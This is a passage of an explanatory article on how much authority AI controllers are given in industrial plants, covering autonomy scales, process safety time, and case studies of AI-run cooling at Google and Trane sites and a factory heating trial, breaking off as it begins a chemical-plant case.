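# How much authority AI should have in industrial control, and what determines it

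## How industrial plants are controlled and how autonomy is graded

Industrial control systems are the sensors, controllers, networks and operator screens that run physical processes such as power generation, oil refining, water treatment and the cooling of large buildings. Engineers also call them operational technology, to distinguish them from office information technology. In most plants, automatic controllers have long adjusted valves and motors from moment to moment, while people in a control room watch the process, set its targets and deal with faults.

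The artificial intelligence (AI) now entering these systems has widely varying authority. Some programs only forecast when a pump will need repair. Others recommend a new temperature, which the operator may ignore. Still others send commands to the plant all day without anyone approving each one. How much authority such software should have depends at least as much on the plant as on the software, because the same wrong command can cause a nuisance in one process and an explosion in another.

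### One loop and the layers above it

In an imaginary example, a chemical works warms a liquid in a tank before use. Liquid enters through an inlet valve and leaves through a pump, and steam in a coil supplies the heat. A sensor measures the temperature once a second. A controller compares each reading with the setpoint, the target value for the loop (say 80 °C), and adjusts the steam valve to reduce the difference. If the valve is normally 40% open and the controller adds 5 percentage points for every degree of shortfall, it opens the valve to 50% when the reading is 78 °C. As the liquid warms, the shortfall shrinks and the controller moves the valve back towards 40%. Practical controllers usually also add up the error over time, so that a small but persistent shortfall eventually produces a larger correction. A second loop of the same kind holds the liquid level by moving the inlet valve.

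Loops like these make up regulatory control. Supervisory control is the slower layer above them, in which a person or an automatic system chooses setpoints and switches equipment on and off. For example, a person might lower the tank's temperature setpoint to 75 °C for the afternoon because the next batch is thinner.

An industrial site has hundreds or thousands of control loops. Engineers commonly sort the equipment using the Purdue model, which divides it into layers numbered from the process upwards. In December 2025, the American and Australian cyber security agencies, CISA and ASD's ACSC, led joint guidance on AI in operational technology that used the model to show where AI already works or might work.

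| Purdue level | Equipment | In the tank example | AI uses listed by CISA and ASD's ACSC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Sensors, valves, motors | Thermometer, level gauge, steam and inlet valves | Source of data for training models |
| 1 | Local controllers, such as programmable logic controllers | The box that runs the two loops | Small pre-trained models that detect anomalies, balance loads or maintain a known safe state |
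| 2 | Supervisory systems for one process or line, with operator screens | The screen on which the operator changes the setpoint | Early signs of equipment trouble, with an alert to the operator |
| 3 | Site-wide systems, such as production management and data archives | The batch schedule and last year's temperatures | Maintenance forecasts and recommendations to operators |
| 4 and 5 | Business networks | Orders and accounts | Large language models and software agents for business processes, and analysis of exported plant data |

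At Levels 2 and 3, the listed uses mostly end with a person reading an alert or a recommendation. The exceptions are lower down, in the controllers, where a small model may balance loads by itself. But the layer on which a program runs does not determine its authority. A program on a business network could change the tank's temperature if given a path to do so, and a model inside a controller may only flag odd readings. The Purdue numbers measure distance from the process, not autonomy, although some autonomy scales also run from 0 to 5.

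A safety instrumented system has its own sensors, logic and valves, separate from the normal controls, and brings the plant to a safe state when a measurement crosses a limit, whatever the normal controls are doing. *Functional safety* (2016), the International Electrotechnical Commission's standard for the process industry, gives the requirements for a system that people can trust to achieve or maintain that state. On the tank, the system might be a float switch near the rim, wired to its own shut-off valve on the inlet pipe. The switch is inactive most of the time and has no role in optimising the process.

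The value of overfill protection depends on its sharing no vital part with the level control loop, and some plants get this wrong. Britain's Health and Safety Executive investigated a petrol overfill in a unit that recovers fuel vapour and found that the overfill protection ran on the normal control system (*Overfill of vapour recovery units*, 2023). When that system failed, it left the valves open and disabled the protection, and liquid flowed through the unit and out of the air stack. The over-temperature protection and the emergency shutdown relied on the same system, so the failure disabled them too.

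### Fast automatic action is old

Nobody has ever approved the steam valve's individual movements. Gamer and Isaksson, researchers at the automation company ABB, use a car's anti-lock brakes as an example of this kind of control. The algorithm may combine many inputs, but those inputs are highly structured and the range of possible actions is small. The researchers reserve the word "autonomy" for the gradual handover of the more complex decisions that people still make, beyond what the control loops handle.

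*Unmanned and Autonomous Systems* (Borghesan, Zagorowska and Mercangöz, 2022) reviews control decisions in the process and energy industries. Control room operators coordinate the automatic functions, respond to alarms, handle disturbances and keep the plant on its targets. Some plants relieve them of part of this work with model predictive control, in which a controller repeatedly uses a model of the process to choose the best next moves within limits. Operators still supervise the controller, and people still largely handle abnormal events. When a machine trips or the power dips, someone has to decide, with limited time and information, which pump to stop, which flow to divert and which automatic function to switch off. If the operators cannot regain control, the safety systems shut the process down.

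The job of supervising automated systems is also decades old. The US National Research Council's *Supervisory Control Systems* (1983) described fifteen years of growth in jobs that combined "very high levels of responsibility and very little to do". AI changes the range of decisions that a machine could plausibly take over from the people in those jobs. The dispute is about who chooses the goals, setpoints and responses to faults.

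Wiese, however, in *The road from automation to autonomous systems*, another article from ABB, expected AI to make control loops unnecessary, including the fast ones. The standard objection is that a loop is deterministic (the same reading always produces the same valve movement), while the output of machine learning is probabilistic. Wiese replied that a plant with thousands of interacting loops may not be deterministic as a whole either, and that a probabilistic response of 80% might soon become 99%. The first point is somewhat persuasive, but the second seems weak for this layer of the plant. If 99% means one wrong action in a hundred, a controller that acts once a second would make 864 errors a day. Wiese expected the change to come slowly because so much equipment is already in place.

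For the slower decisions, the AI's role ranges from advisory mode to direct control. In advisory mode, the AI recommends an action, and a person decides what to do and carries it out. In direct control, the AI's output goes to the plant without a person approving each action. In an intermediate arrangement, called human-in-the-loop, the software prepares a command and sends it only after a person approves. Engineers use the term human-on-the-loop when the system acts by itself while a person monitors it and can intervene.

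Write access is the technical ability to change a setpoint, a command or the control logic, rather than only read data. Advisory software does not need it. Software that waits for approval normally has it already, so only a rule in a program prevents it from controlling the plant directly. Approval is therefore a weaker barrier than it looks. This is one reason why engineers who allow either approval-based or direct control also want a fallback, meaning that control returns to the conventional controller or to manual operation when the AI fails or leaves its limits.

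### Three scales of autonomy

Attempts to put numbers on this range go back to the 1970s and to work far from any factory. Sheridan and Verplank (1978), in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, studied the remote control of underwater vehicles and their mechanical arms. Their scale has ten levels, which in paraphrase run as follows:

1. The person does the whole job and leaves only the execution to the computer.
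2. The computer works out the options.
3. The computer works out the options and suggests one, which the person need not follow.
4. The computer selects an action, and the person may or may not carry it out.
5. The computer selects an action and carries it out if the person approves.
6. The computer selects an action and announces it early enough for the person to stop it.
7. The computer does the whole job and always reports what it did.
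8. The computer does the whole job and reports only if the person asks.
9. The computer does the whole job and reports only if its own program calls for a report.
10. The computer determines whether to do the job at all, and whether to report it.

The scale separates forms of consent well. Level 5 requires a person's approval, whereas Level 6 lets the computer act unless a person objects. The scale is less useful for describing how the computer learned about the situation, because Levels 2 and above are defined on the assumption that a person or system has already gathered the facts.

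Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000) addressed that gap by splitting a task into four stages: acquiring information, analysing it, selecting a decision, and carrying out the action. A designer can automate each stage to a different degree, from fully manual to fully automatic, so a design gets four grades instead of one. For the tank, the stages would be reading the thermometer, inferring that scale on the coil is blocking the heat, choosing to raise the steam pressure, and raising it. In their view, automation changes people's work rather than simply removing it, so they proposed judging a design first by its effect on human performance, and then by its reliability and the consequences of wrong decisions.

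The third scale comes from industry. Gamer and Isaksson adapted the levels carmakers use for self-driving and based them on two dimensions, the scope of the automated task and the role of the human. They published the scale as an opinion piece and called it a work in progress. Level 0 means no autonomy, though it allows for extensive low-level automation. At Level 1, the system assists with information or advice. At Level 2, it takes control in certain situations for a limited time when an operator asks it to, as a ship's autopilot does while the captain remains fully responsible. At Level 3, it takes control in certain situations while people confirm its proposals or stand by as the fallback. Their example is a mining machine that drills holes and then charges them with explosives. At Level 4, the system has full control in certain situations and learns from past actions. At Level 5, it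 handles every situation and no people are needed. Gamer and Isaksson consider the boundary between Levels 2 and 3 the most important, because people have an active role below it and a passive role at most above it.

Suppose the chemical works buys an optimiser that chooses a new temperature setpoint for its tank every ten minutes, based on the batch schedule and the price of steam. The optimiser enters each setpoint automatically and displays the change. The operator can switch it off and handles all faults. On the scale of Sheridan and Verplank, this is Level 7. Warning the operator a few minutes before each change would make it Level 6, and only recording the change in a log would make it Level 8, so the level depends on when and how the operator is informed. In the scheme of Parasuraman and colleagues, all four stages are automated for choosing setpoints, but only information gathering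 is automated for faults. On the ABB scale, the same software counts as Level 2 if the operator has the active role of turning it on for a few hours at a time and watching it, and as Level 3 if it runs routinely with the operator as a passive fallback.

Other arrangements of the same tank pull the scales further apart. The table applies the published definitions to four of them.

| Arrangement | Sheridan and Verplank | Parasuraman and colleagues | Gamer and Isaksson |
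|---|---|---|---|
| The temperature loop alone holds 80 °C | 7 or 8, for moving the valve | All four stages automatic, for moving the valve | 0 |
| The optimiser recommends a setpoint and the operator types it in | 3 or 4 | Information and analysis automatic, decision shared, action manual | 1 |
| The optimiser enters the setpoint after the operator approves | 5 | Information, analysis and action automatic, decision shared | 1 or 3 |
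| The optimiser enters the setpoint by itself | 6, 7 or 8 | All four stages automatic, for the setpoint | 2 or 3 |

The top row shows the widest gap. A plain temperature loop, a technology from the last century, scores 7 or 8 out of 10 on Sheridan and Verplank's scale and 0 out of 5 on ABB's. Both grades are right by their own definitions, because Sheridan and Verplank graded any task, however small, while the ABB researchers excluded low-level automation. Wiese, who also borrowed from the car industry and wrote for the same company magazine, put a control loop at Level 1 and ordinary control-room operation at Level 2, and placed today's plants between Levels 2 and 3. The third row is also hard to grade. A person who approves every setpoint is as active as one who receives advice, which suggests ABB's Level 1, but the text of ABB's Level 3 expressly includes both people who confirm proposed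 solutions and people who only stand by. Human-in-the-loop and human-on-the-loop can therefore have the same ABB level.

A whole plant is also hard to grade with a single level, because its parts can differ in autonomy. Borghesan and colleagues call a system autonomous when it can finish a task with no help from a person, and they apply this definition one task at a time. Their example is a plant of three units in which the regulatory control of one unit is at Level 5, the plantwide supervisory control is at Level 3, and other parts are at Level 0. An average would suggest moderate autonomy everywhere, which is true of hardly any part of the plant, and the highest level would hide the places where nothing works without a person. The gap between levels matters most during a fault, when the Level 5 unit still needs commands and its neighbours need an operator.

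Some researchers doubt that the scales are useful. In *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design*, Jamieson and Skraaning question whether the existing data on human performance can support design decisions in complex workplaces, and whether such frameworks have much predictive value. That is a serious objection to picking a level from a chart and expecting operators to perform accordingly. It matters less when the scales are used to describe who does what, which is how regulators and suppliers often use them (the US nuclear regulator has drawn up levels of its own). In oil drilling, de Wardt, Cayeux and colleagues proposed a more detailed scheme in *Taxonomy Describing Levels of Autonomous Drilling Systems*. They score a system on ten traits, including the complexity of its environment, its situational awareness, its handling of risk and its ability to learn, and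 they reject the idea that autonomy requires the absence of people. Ten scores describe a system more accurately than a single level but are harder to compare. For most purposes, it is enough to state the task, the scale used and what is left to the operator.

### Process safety time

None of the three scales includes time, although the time available to respond can rule out some levels regardless of their merits. The relevant measure is process safety time. *Process Safety Time*, from EEMUA, an association of industrial equipment users, follows an international standard in defining it as the period between a failure in the process or its control system and the hazardous event that follows if the safety function does not act.

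The liquid in the tank normally stands 30 cm below the rim. The inlet valve sticks open, the outlet pump cannot keep up, and the level rises by 5 cm a minute. The tank overflows after six minutes, which is the process safety time. A high-level alarm sounds when the liquid has risen 10 cm, which takes two minutes. The operator then needs five minutes: half a minute to notice the alarm, two minutes to work out the cause, half a minute to plan a response, and two minutes to walk to a hand valve and close it.

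A person can protect the tank only if

time to alarm + time to respond < process safety time.

Here the left side is 2 + 5 = 7 minutes and the right side is 6. The operator makes no mistake but closes the valve one minute after the tank starts to overflow. If the tank has a floor area of 10 square metres, about 500 litres spill in that minute.

An AI that waits for approval does not solve the problem. If the operator still needs the five minutes before approving, the approval comes at minute seven, however quickly the software found the fault. Suppose the software can close a second valve remotely, which saves the walk, and the valve takes half a minute to shut. An operator who checks the diagnosis properly now finishes after five and a half minutes. That leaves thirty seconds, provided that somebody is at the screen, no other alarm needs attention and nobody hesitates. An operator who approves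 at once without checking will finish well within the time limit, but the approval then adds delay without verifying anything.

British guidance written after a real overfill gives reasons to distrust that thirty-second margin. In December 2005 a petrol tank at the Buncefield depot north of London overflowed and the vapour exploded. HSE's *Safety and environmental standards for fuel storage sites* (2009), written by a group of regulators, companies and trade unions, tells site owners to estimate how long a task takes by walking through it with operators, and to add an allowance for uncertainty, hesitation and poor communication. It asks them to consider both the newest operator and an experienced one who has never dealt with that particular alarm. People may also hesitate to shut down an operation if they expect to be criticised later.

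Even when an operator has ample time to respond, the same guidance requires the site owner to assume that an ordinary alarm with a human response will fail at least one time in ten. To claim a lower failure rate, the owner must formally assess the whole chain, including the person. The group thought a protection system that includes an operator was unlikely to exceed the lowest of the safety integrity levels, which the functional safety standards use to grade reliability.

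HSE's remarks on checking also apply to the approval of AI actions, although HSE was writing about two people and a valve. It says that a second person who relies on the same information as the first will tend to repeat the first person's error, in which case the check has no benefit. It adds that someone who knows a check will follow may take less care. An operator who approves a command after reading only the AI's own summary of the tank is in the same position as that second person. To count as protection, the operator would need a separate view of the tank level, such as another gauge, and time to look at it.

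A simple float switch can protect the tank within its six-minute process safety time. Set 20 cm above the normal level, it trips at minute four and closes its own valve by minute four and a half, leaving ninety seconds to spare. PTQ (2025), a refining trade magazine, divides process safety time into the time before the trip and the time left for the safety function to act, which here are four minutes and two. The 2009 report calls for overfill protection that is physically and electrically separate from the tank gauge and preferably automatic. The switch does not require AI, and once it is in place, it matters much less whether the optimiser above it runs in advisory mode or in direct control.

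Automatic action has hazards too. HSE's group noted that a valve that shuts too fast can send a damaging pressure surge up a pipeline, and it allowed other measures at existing tanks where an automatic system would create worse risks elsewhere. Plant owners can also give the operator more time by filling the tank more slowly. If the liquid rose at half the speed, the alarm would sound after four minutes, the same operator would finish after nine, and the tank would overflow after twelve. Setting the alarm at a lower level would also give the operator more time, but ordinary ripples in the liquid would set off more false alarms.

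Borghesan and colleagues judge that the reactions of control room operators are usually not time critical, which seems right for setpoints and schedules. The six-minute tank belongs to the minority of tasks that need a fast reaction. For those tasks, requiring human approval for every action would make the plant more dangerous if nothing else protected it.

### What might decide the level

Time is therefore the first factor that may explain why one plant gives AI direct control and another does not. Where people are too slow, it favours some kind of automatic action. Two other possible factors are the reversibility and severity of the harm. A setpoint that is 3 °C too high is reversible, since someone can lower it and the liquid will cool, while spilt petrol does not return to the tank. Severity is a separate factor. Water and petrol overflow after the same six minutes and are about equally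 hard to put back, but only petrol can explode. Where mistakes are minor and easy to undo, an owner can let an AI act and correct it afterwards. Otherwise, each command needs a barrier in front of it, although, as in the tank example, that barrier need not be a person.

Sensing and independent protection depend on how the owner has built and maintained the plant. At Buncefield, according to an analysis held by the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, the float of the tank gauge stuck so often that staff used alarm clocks to time the filling. The tank's alarms took their signal from the same gauge, so they were effectively disabled. A separate high-level switch might still have prevented the overflow, but it was in the wrong position, and the company that installed and maintained it had not understood its design. An AI using the same gauge would have had no better information about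 the level than the staff did. The case also shows why protective devices should be tested before they are counted as protection.

For an off-site optimiser to change setpoints directly, the owner must open a network path into the plant. An intruder may be able to use the same path, and a plant that has come to depend on it may lose its supervision when the link fails.

Cost and staffing may matter more than any of these in practice. Borghesan and colleagues expect the cost of automating a task to grow very steeply, perhaps exponentially, with its complexity. Recycled material streams, shared steam supplies, small buffer tanks, frequent product changes and uneven raw materials all make a plant more complex. The researchers judge that current technology could run an air separation unit unattended, but not a pulp and paper mill. An owner with enough staff will weigh the cost of automation against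 a slightly higher profit, while an owner who cannot find operators will weigh it against closing the plant, and may accept a level of autonomy that the first would refuse. As autonomy rises, the remaining operators each watch more equipment, get less practice, and have to step in only for the most critical upsets. The researchers suspect this could limit how far plants can raise autonomy step by step.

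Law is the last factor that might determine how much authority AI has. It can forbid an arrangement, require a person to oversee it, or leave the choice to the owner and assign blame afterwards. Gamer and Isaksson observed that the legal questions about problems that occur while a system is in control had not been fully addressed. They listed liability, risk, benefit and the maturity of the technology among the factors that will influence which level of autonomy a company wants.

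## Cooling data centres and buildings: from advice to direct control

Google moved the AI that manages cooling in its data centres from advisory mode to direct control in about two years. Data centres remove heat from their servers with pumps, chillers (large machines that cool water) and cooling towers, which release the heat outdoors. Evans and Gao (2016), in *DeepMind AI Reduces Google Data Centre Cooling Bill by 40%*, explained that fixed rules run this equipment poorly because the machines affect one another in complicated ways, the weather changes, and a model tuned for one building may not suit the next.

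### Recommendations in 2016

Google and its AI laboratory DeepMind trained groups of neural networks on records from thousands of sensors, including temperatures, pump speeds and setpoints. One group predicted the building's power usage effectiveness (PUE), which is its total energy use divided by the energy its computers use. Two more groups predicted temperature and pressure over the next hour, to check that the recommended actions would keep the building within its limits. The data centre's managers received the recommendations and decided whether to carry them out, according to MIT Technology Review's *Google just gave control over data center cooling to an AI* (2018).

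Evans and Gao reported a 40% cut in the energy used for cooling, which equalled 15% of the PUE overhead, the energy that does not reach the computers. Suppose the computers draw 10 MW and the whole building draws 11.2 MW, a PUE of 1.12. The overhead is 1.2 MW, so the saving is 15% of that, or 0.18 MW. Since this is also 40% of the cooling power, cooling drew 0.45 MW before the change. The building's total consumption falls by only 1.6%, but that saves almost 1,600 megawatt-hours a year.

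Evans and Gao's evidence was a live test at a data centre, illustrated with a graph of one typical day. PUE fell when the team turned the recommendations on and rose again when they turned them off. This is a better test than comparing one year with another, because the building stays the same and the weather changes little. But the evidence was published in a company's blog post about its own product. Lazic and colleagues, who worked on another cooling controller for Google's data centres, criticised the claim in 2018 for lacking peer review and reproducibility, according to *Digital Twin-Based Cooling System Optimization for Data Center* (2026).

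### Direct control in 2018

The pressure for more autonomy came from the operators. *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control* (Gamble and Gao, 2018) reports that the recommendations had taught the operators some new practices, such as spreading the cooling load over more machines, but took too much effort and supervision to carry out. The operators asked whether they could have the same savings without making the changes by hand. Advisory mode depends on people having the time and patience to consider each piece of advice, even though it usually looks like the cautious choice.

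In the new version, software in the cloud takes readings from thousands of sensors every five minutes. Neural networks predict how different combinations of actions would affect energy use, and the software selects the combination that uses the least energy within a set of safety limits. It sends the commands to the data centre, where the local control system checks them and carries them out. This happens 288 times a day, far more than an operator could examine. On the ABB scale, the system went from Level 1 to Level 3, with people monitoring it and ready to take over if needed.

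Gamble and Gao list eight safeguards, two of which act before a command reaches any machine. First, the software estimates its confidence in each possible action and discards those with low confidence. Second, the chosen action must pass two checks, one in the cloud against the operators' limits and one on site against the local control system's own limits. The on-site check still works if the cloud software is faulty, but it would not catch a wrong temperature reading that both checks relied on.

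The other six safeguards apply while the AI is in control. The site continuously monitors the AI for breaches of the limits, and a breach automatically moves the plant to a neutral state. Transfers of control are gradual, to avoid sudden changes in the equipment. The cloud and the site stay in constant communication. The rules that ran the plant before the AI remain available as a backup, and an operator can override the AI or leave AI control at any time. Several of these safeguards are parts of one fallback, so the plant's ability to run without the AI matters more than the count of eight. The local check is also part of the ordinary control system, so it is no substitute for a safety instrumented system.

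Gamble and Gao wrote that Google had also deliberately restricted the AI to a narrower operating range, accepting smaller energy savings as a result. A scale of autonomy records that the AI gained the authority to act, but not that it had fewer actions to choose from.

### What the 30% measures

Gamble and Gao reported average savings of around 30%, up from 12% when direct control began nine months earlier. They measured kilowatts of electricity per ton of cooling, where a ton is about 3.5 kW of heat removed, and compared the result with the plants' performance before AI control. A plant that once needed 0.60 kW per ton would need 0.42 kW after a 30% improvement. The 40% from 2016 was the fall in cooling energy during an on-and-off test, so comparing the two figures cannot show how much of the savings Google gave up by narrowing the limits.

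The comparison with past performance is weaker evidence than the 2016 test, because anything else that changed in the meantime could also have affected the result. The graph of the improvement plots a trailing twelve-month average, which helps because it covers every season. But if the early values included months before direct control, part of the rise came from those months dropping out of the average. *Safety-first AI for autonomous data center cooling and industrial control* (Gasparik, Gamble and Gao, 2018) is nearly the same text, published on Google's blog. Neither version names the sites or explains how the baseline allowed for changes in weather, load or equipment.

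Dan Fuenffinger, one of the operators, gave the example that in winter the AI produced colder water than usual, which reduced the energy needed for cooling. This is a plausible source of savings, but it does not help separate the AI's contribution from that of other factors.

### The Trane trials

A better test came from buildings that Google did not run. *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Paduraru and colleagues, 2022) described live trials by DeepMind, Google and Trane, a supplier of building management systems. One site was a chiller plant serving several buildings at a university, and the other was a building with shops, restaurants, flats and a clinic.

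Both plants already had a sequence of operations, a program of hand-written rules that decides which machines run and what setpoints they get. The AI took over those decisions and made them every five minutes. It read 50 measurements, which the team had picked from 176, and returned 12 values. Some were setpoints, such as a chilled-water temperature between 40 and 52 °F (about 4 to 11 °C), and others were the numbers of chillers, towers and pumps to run. Google's data-centre system had not chosen how many chillers and pumps to run. The Trane agent's reward was the plant's energy use with a minus sign, so using less energy scored higher.

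The selection worked as follows:

1. The software generated up to 100,000 combinations of settings that satisfied 59 fixed limits on the actions.
2. Ten neural networks predicted the energy use of each combination, and its effect on 24 further limits, such as the temperature of the water supplied to the building.
3. The software discarded combinations that it predicted would break one of those 24 limits.
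4. From the rest, it usually took the one with the lowest predicted energy use. In 5% of rounds it tried a promising but uncertain combination, to learn from the result.

The ten networks also supplied the measure of confidence. They had the same design but different starting values, so they tended to disagree where the data were thin. For an upper limit *u*, a combination survived step 3 only if

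μ + ασ ≤ u,

where μ is the average prediction, σ is the standard deviation across the networks, and α sets the degree of caution (here 1). Suppose the supply water must stay at or below 7.2 °C. A combination with an average prediction of 7.0 °C and a deviation of 0.1 °C passes, because the sum is 7.1 °C. Another with a colder prediction of 6.9 °C but a deviation of 0.5 °C fails, at 7.4 °C. The software gives up some promising settings because it knows too little about them.

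That protection depended on the networks having learned what the settings do, which at first they had not. The old rules had used the same settings so consistently that the networks could predict energy use from the weather and the load without using the settings. Luo and colleagues wrote a few dozen tests based on engineering knowledge, such as whether the prediction rises when too many chillers run at low load, and made the combined score their main criterion for releasing a new model. They also trained on data from the days when the AI was in control, although the old rules had produced about ten times as much. The most useful data came from letting the AI act, which is a problem for anyone who wants proof before granting it authority.

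The AI and the old rules controlled each plant on alternate days for three months. The researchers ignored the first two hours after each handover, so that one controller's effects weren't counted as the other's. They then compared only hours with similar outdoor temperatures and cooling loads. The AI used about 9% less energy at one site and 13% less at the other. It kept within most of the limits most of the time, about as often as the old rules did.

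These figures are smaller than Google's but more convincing. The baseline was also strong, because Trane's rules had been improved in preparation for the trials. But the savings shrank when the weather was hot and the load was high, since the AI has few options when machines are running near full capacity. The test was too short, at three months, to show what the AI would save over a whole year, and the companies that built the system ran it.

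### How control returned to the rules

The old rules controlled the plant by default, and the AI's commands had no effect until an operator flipped a switch. The building management system ran its own safety checks and could modify a command before passing it on. Control returned to the rules automatically if the AI broke a limit by more than a tolerable amount or found no permissible action. Either company could also switch the AI off by hand if it was uncomfortable with the AI's choices, and Trane then had to flip the switch again before the AI could resume.

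The AI sometimes had no permissible action, which was a safeguard but also a practical problem. Facility managers can usually recognise a bad situation, but they had never had to write down every limit in advance, and some of the limits they supplied contradicted one another, which left the AI with no options. The researchers and Trane then worked out which limits were unnecessary and relaxed them. Operators therefore need to revise an AI's limits as they learn, and each revision is itself a safety decision.

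The researchers also withheld some decisions from the AI. The networks predicted 15 minutes ahead, but a chiller could start or stop only once in two hours, so hand-written rules set how many chillers ran. The order in which the chillers took turns had effects that lasted weeks, and the AI did not control it.

### Reinforcement learning or predictive control?

The Trane agent learned from the results of its own actions and retrained every day, so the name "reinforcement learning" fits. Google's data-centre system is harder to classify. The 2016 and 2018 posts use neither that term nor "model predictive control", and a program that predicts the effect of each option, takes the best one within limits and repeats this every five minutes could be either. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics* (Rawat, 2026) describes predictive control as working from an explicit model, and reinforcement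 learning as estimating values from observed experience. Google's networks learned from past data to predict future energy use, and such a prediction can be used either as a model of the plant or as an estimate of an action's value.

Google used predictive control for some of its cooling. *Digital Twin-Based Cooling System Optimization for Data Center* credits Lazic and colleagues with a 17.9% cost reduction by this method at Google's data centres. But Luo and colleagues call their own algorithm "similar" to the one that Gamble and Gao described. This makes it more likely that Gamble and Gao were describing reinforcement learning, though the remark is brief and was made four years later.

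What a controller is called matters less for safety than whether it experiments on the live plant, and both kinds can. *Reinforcement Learning Applications* (2019) describes a predictive controller for data-centre fans and water flow that learned its model through random, safe exploration. The name does affect claims about which system came first. MIT Technology Review quoted DeepMind's Mustafa Suleyman as calling Google's system the first autonomous industrial control system at this scale. If predictive control counts, that claim needs qualifying, since engineers had applied it to chiller plants by 2012.

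### Why cooling came early

Large cooling systems respond slowly enough that operators usually have time to notice a poor setpoint and reverse it. A controller that acts every five minutes can work on these systems, though it would be almost useless on the tank that overflows in six. Cooling systems also already have plenty of sensors. Success is easy to measure because the owner mainly wants to reduce electricity use, which is metered, and the other goals are mostly temperatures. The existing control rules provide a fallback that is known to work.

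The consequences of failure also favour direct control of cooling, though less clearly. Overheating a data centre mainly causes financial loss, whereas the owners of chemical and gas plants that use reinforcement learning must also consider fire and toxic releases. The financial loss can still be large. *Dual-Loop Control in DCVerse* (Zhang, Yan and colleagues, 2026) cites a finding that nearly 20% of high-impact data-centre incidents cost more than $1 million. Google also owned the buildings, employed the operators and developed the AI, so it did not have to persuade a customer to accept the risk.

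### A factory heating system in simulation and in reality

These conditions limit the damage a poor controller can do, but they do not improve the controller itself. *The Challenges of Using Reinforcement Learning for Controlling Industrial Energy Systems* (Lademann, Vincent and colleagues, 2026) analysed a controller for the heating network of the ETA Research Factory, a test site with real equipment. The network has two gas-fired units that produce heat and electricity, a boiler, and hot water storage tanks. Every three minutes, the controller switched these on or off and chose among preset operating points. Local controllers still handled pumps, valves and temperatures.

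The developers trained the controller in a simulator they had adjusted to match the real plant. Over two days, the simulated gas and electricity totals came within 5 to 6% of the measured ones. The developers then compared the controller with the factory's existing rules over 90 simulated days and three real ones.

| Measure | Rules, simulated | AI, simulated | Rules, real | AI, real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
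| Operating cost (euro cents per kWh) | 8.8 | 7.2 | 8.3 | 8.6 |
| Shortfall below target temperature (°C) | 1.1 | 0.9 | 1.1 | 3.5 |
| Energy efficiency (%) | 69.7 | 72.1 | 74.7 | 72.4 |
| Mean running time of the heat-and-power units (hours, longer is better) | 15.6 | 4.4 | 11.2 | 10.8 |
| CO₂ emissions (g per kWh) | 266.2 | 242.3 | 279.6 | 275.8 |

In simulation, the AI cut operating costs by 18% and did better than the rules on every measure except wear. On the real plant, it cost almost 4% more than the rules, supplied noticeably cooler water, and kept only a small advantage in emissions. It left one heat-and-power unit idle and kept switching the main storage tank between charging and discharging, without exploiting changes in electricity prices. Lademann and colleagues attribute this mainly to the lack of forecasts and to a reward that gave too little weight to later savings.

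The result is a warning against granting authority based on performance in a simulator, even a carefully adjusted one. Three days at one research site are too few to condemn the method, though, and the real tests began from different conditions. The plant remained stable throughout. If the storage temperature left its permitted range, the old rules took over until it returned, and then the AI resumed without waiting for a person. This fallback protects the equipment, but it doesn't stop a controller from wasting money indefinitely while the temperature stays in range.

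### Shadow mode and staged rollout

Increasing the AI's authority in stages can reveal such problems sooner. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, recommends starting with recorded data and simulator stress tests, then replaying real conditions in a digital twin, a simulated copy of the plant. In the next stage, shadow mode, the AI computes actions from live data and the software only logs them, while the existing controller runs the plant. A limited live trial with guardrails follows. The AI enters full use only after the owner has tested the monitoring and the procedure for returning control to the existing controller.

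Shadow mode needs no write access, so it is about as safe as a trial on live data can be. Engineers can see whether the AI would have broken a limit or done something no operator would accept, but not what would have happened next. At the Darmstadt researchers' factory, a shadow trial might have exposed the constant switching of the storage tank, but it could not have measured the 3.5 °C shortfall, because the old rules would still have been controlling the water heating. In advisory mode, people carry out some of the advice and observe the results, so Google's two years of recommendations may have been useful preparation, whatever the operators thought of the extra work.

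*LC-Opt* (Naug, Guillen and colleagues, 2025) gives developers of controllers for liquid-cooled computers a shared simulator for the early stages of their work. The simulator is built on a digital twin of the cooling system of Frontier, a supercomputer at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in the United States. Developers can run learned and conventional controllers on the same simulated plant, where the controllers set coolant temperatures, flow rates and valve openings. The researchers also converted trained controllers into decision trees, whose rules engineers can inspect more easily than a neural network.

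Zhang and colleagues' system still checks actions after the rollout. A digital twin simulates each proposed action, and the software replaces an unsafe one with the nearest safe alternative, a form of validation that researchers have also tried with language-model agents. An expert may then approve or change the action. The researchers report energy savings of up to 4.09% over conventional control in case studies on a real data centre's cooling system. They cite surveys in which the share of respondents who trusted AI decisions fell from 76% in 2022 to 58% in 2024. Optional expert approval may help with trust, but using it for every action would bring back the work that Google's operators wanted to stop doing.

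### How much of this has reached real plants

Some recent systems do run real equipment. *Digital Twin-Based Cooling System Optimization for Data Center* cites a 2025 study by Zhan and colleagues, who reported energy savings of 14 to 21% in a working data centre. Their controller used offline reinforcement learning, which learns from existing records. *From Data to Valves* (2026) describes a system for buildings that acts every five minutes, like the Trane agent, but controls at a lower level by setting the chilled-water valves directly. It learns on a device in the building, so it does not depend on the cloud. A separate model estimates what would have happened without the AI, so the owner can continually check the claimed benefit.

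Such deployments are still a minority. Ullah, Begum and Ullah (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence for Energy Optimization in Data Centers*, classified 28 studies of control methods and found that 18 tested them only in simulation and 5 on physical hardware or in a production facility. They conclude that evidence from deployment lags behind the sophistication of the algorithms. Their count is rough, because one person classified the papers from their abstracts, and it may miss systems that companies run but never write about. One review they cite reports savings of roughly 2 to 89% for machine learning and 5 to 90% for simpler heuristic methods, ranges that overlap too much to show that a learned controller will beat well-tuned rules.

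## Chemical and gas plants: similar tasks, different authority

Learned controllers also run equipment in chemical and gas plants, but companies give AI very different amounts of authority. At a chemical plant in Japan and a gas plant in Saudi Arabia, AI sends commands to the process. Evonik Oxeno, a German chemical business, uses it to recommend operating conditions to people, who then decide. Honeywell, a supplier of control systems, sells an assistant that warns operators before an alarm sounds, and the operators decide how to respond.

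### Two valves at Yokkaichi

The Japanese plant, in Yokkaichi, makes butadiene, a raw material for synthetic rubber. It belonged to the chemical company JSR until April 2022 and now belongs to ENEOS Materials. A distillation column there separates butadiene from substances that boil at nearly the same temperature, which takes a lot of heat and steady conditions. Some of the heat is cheap waste heat, and the rest comes from steam, which costs more.

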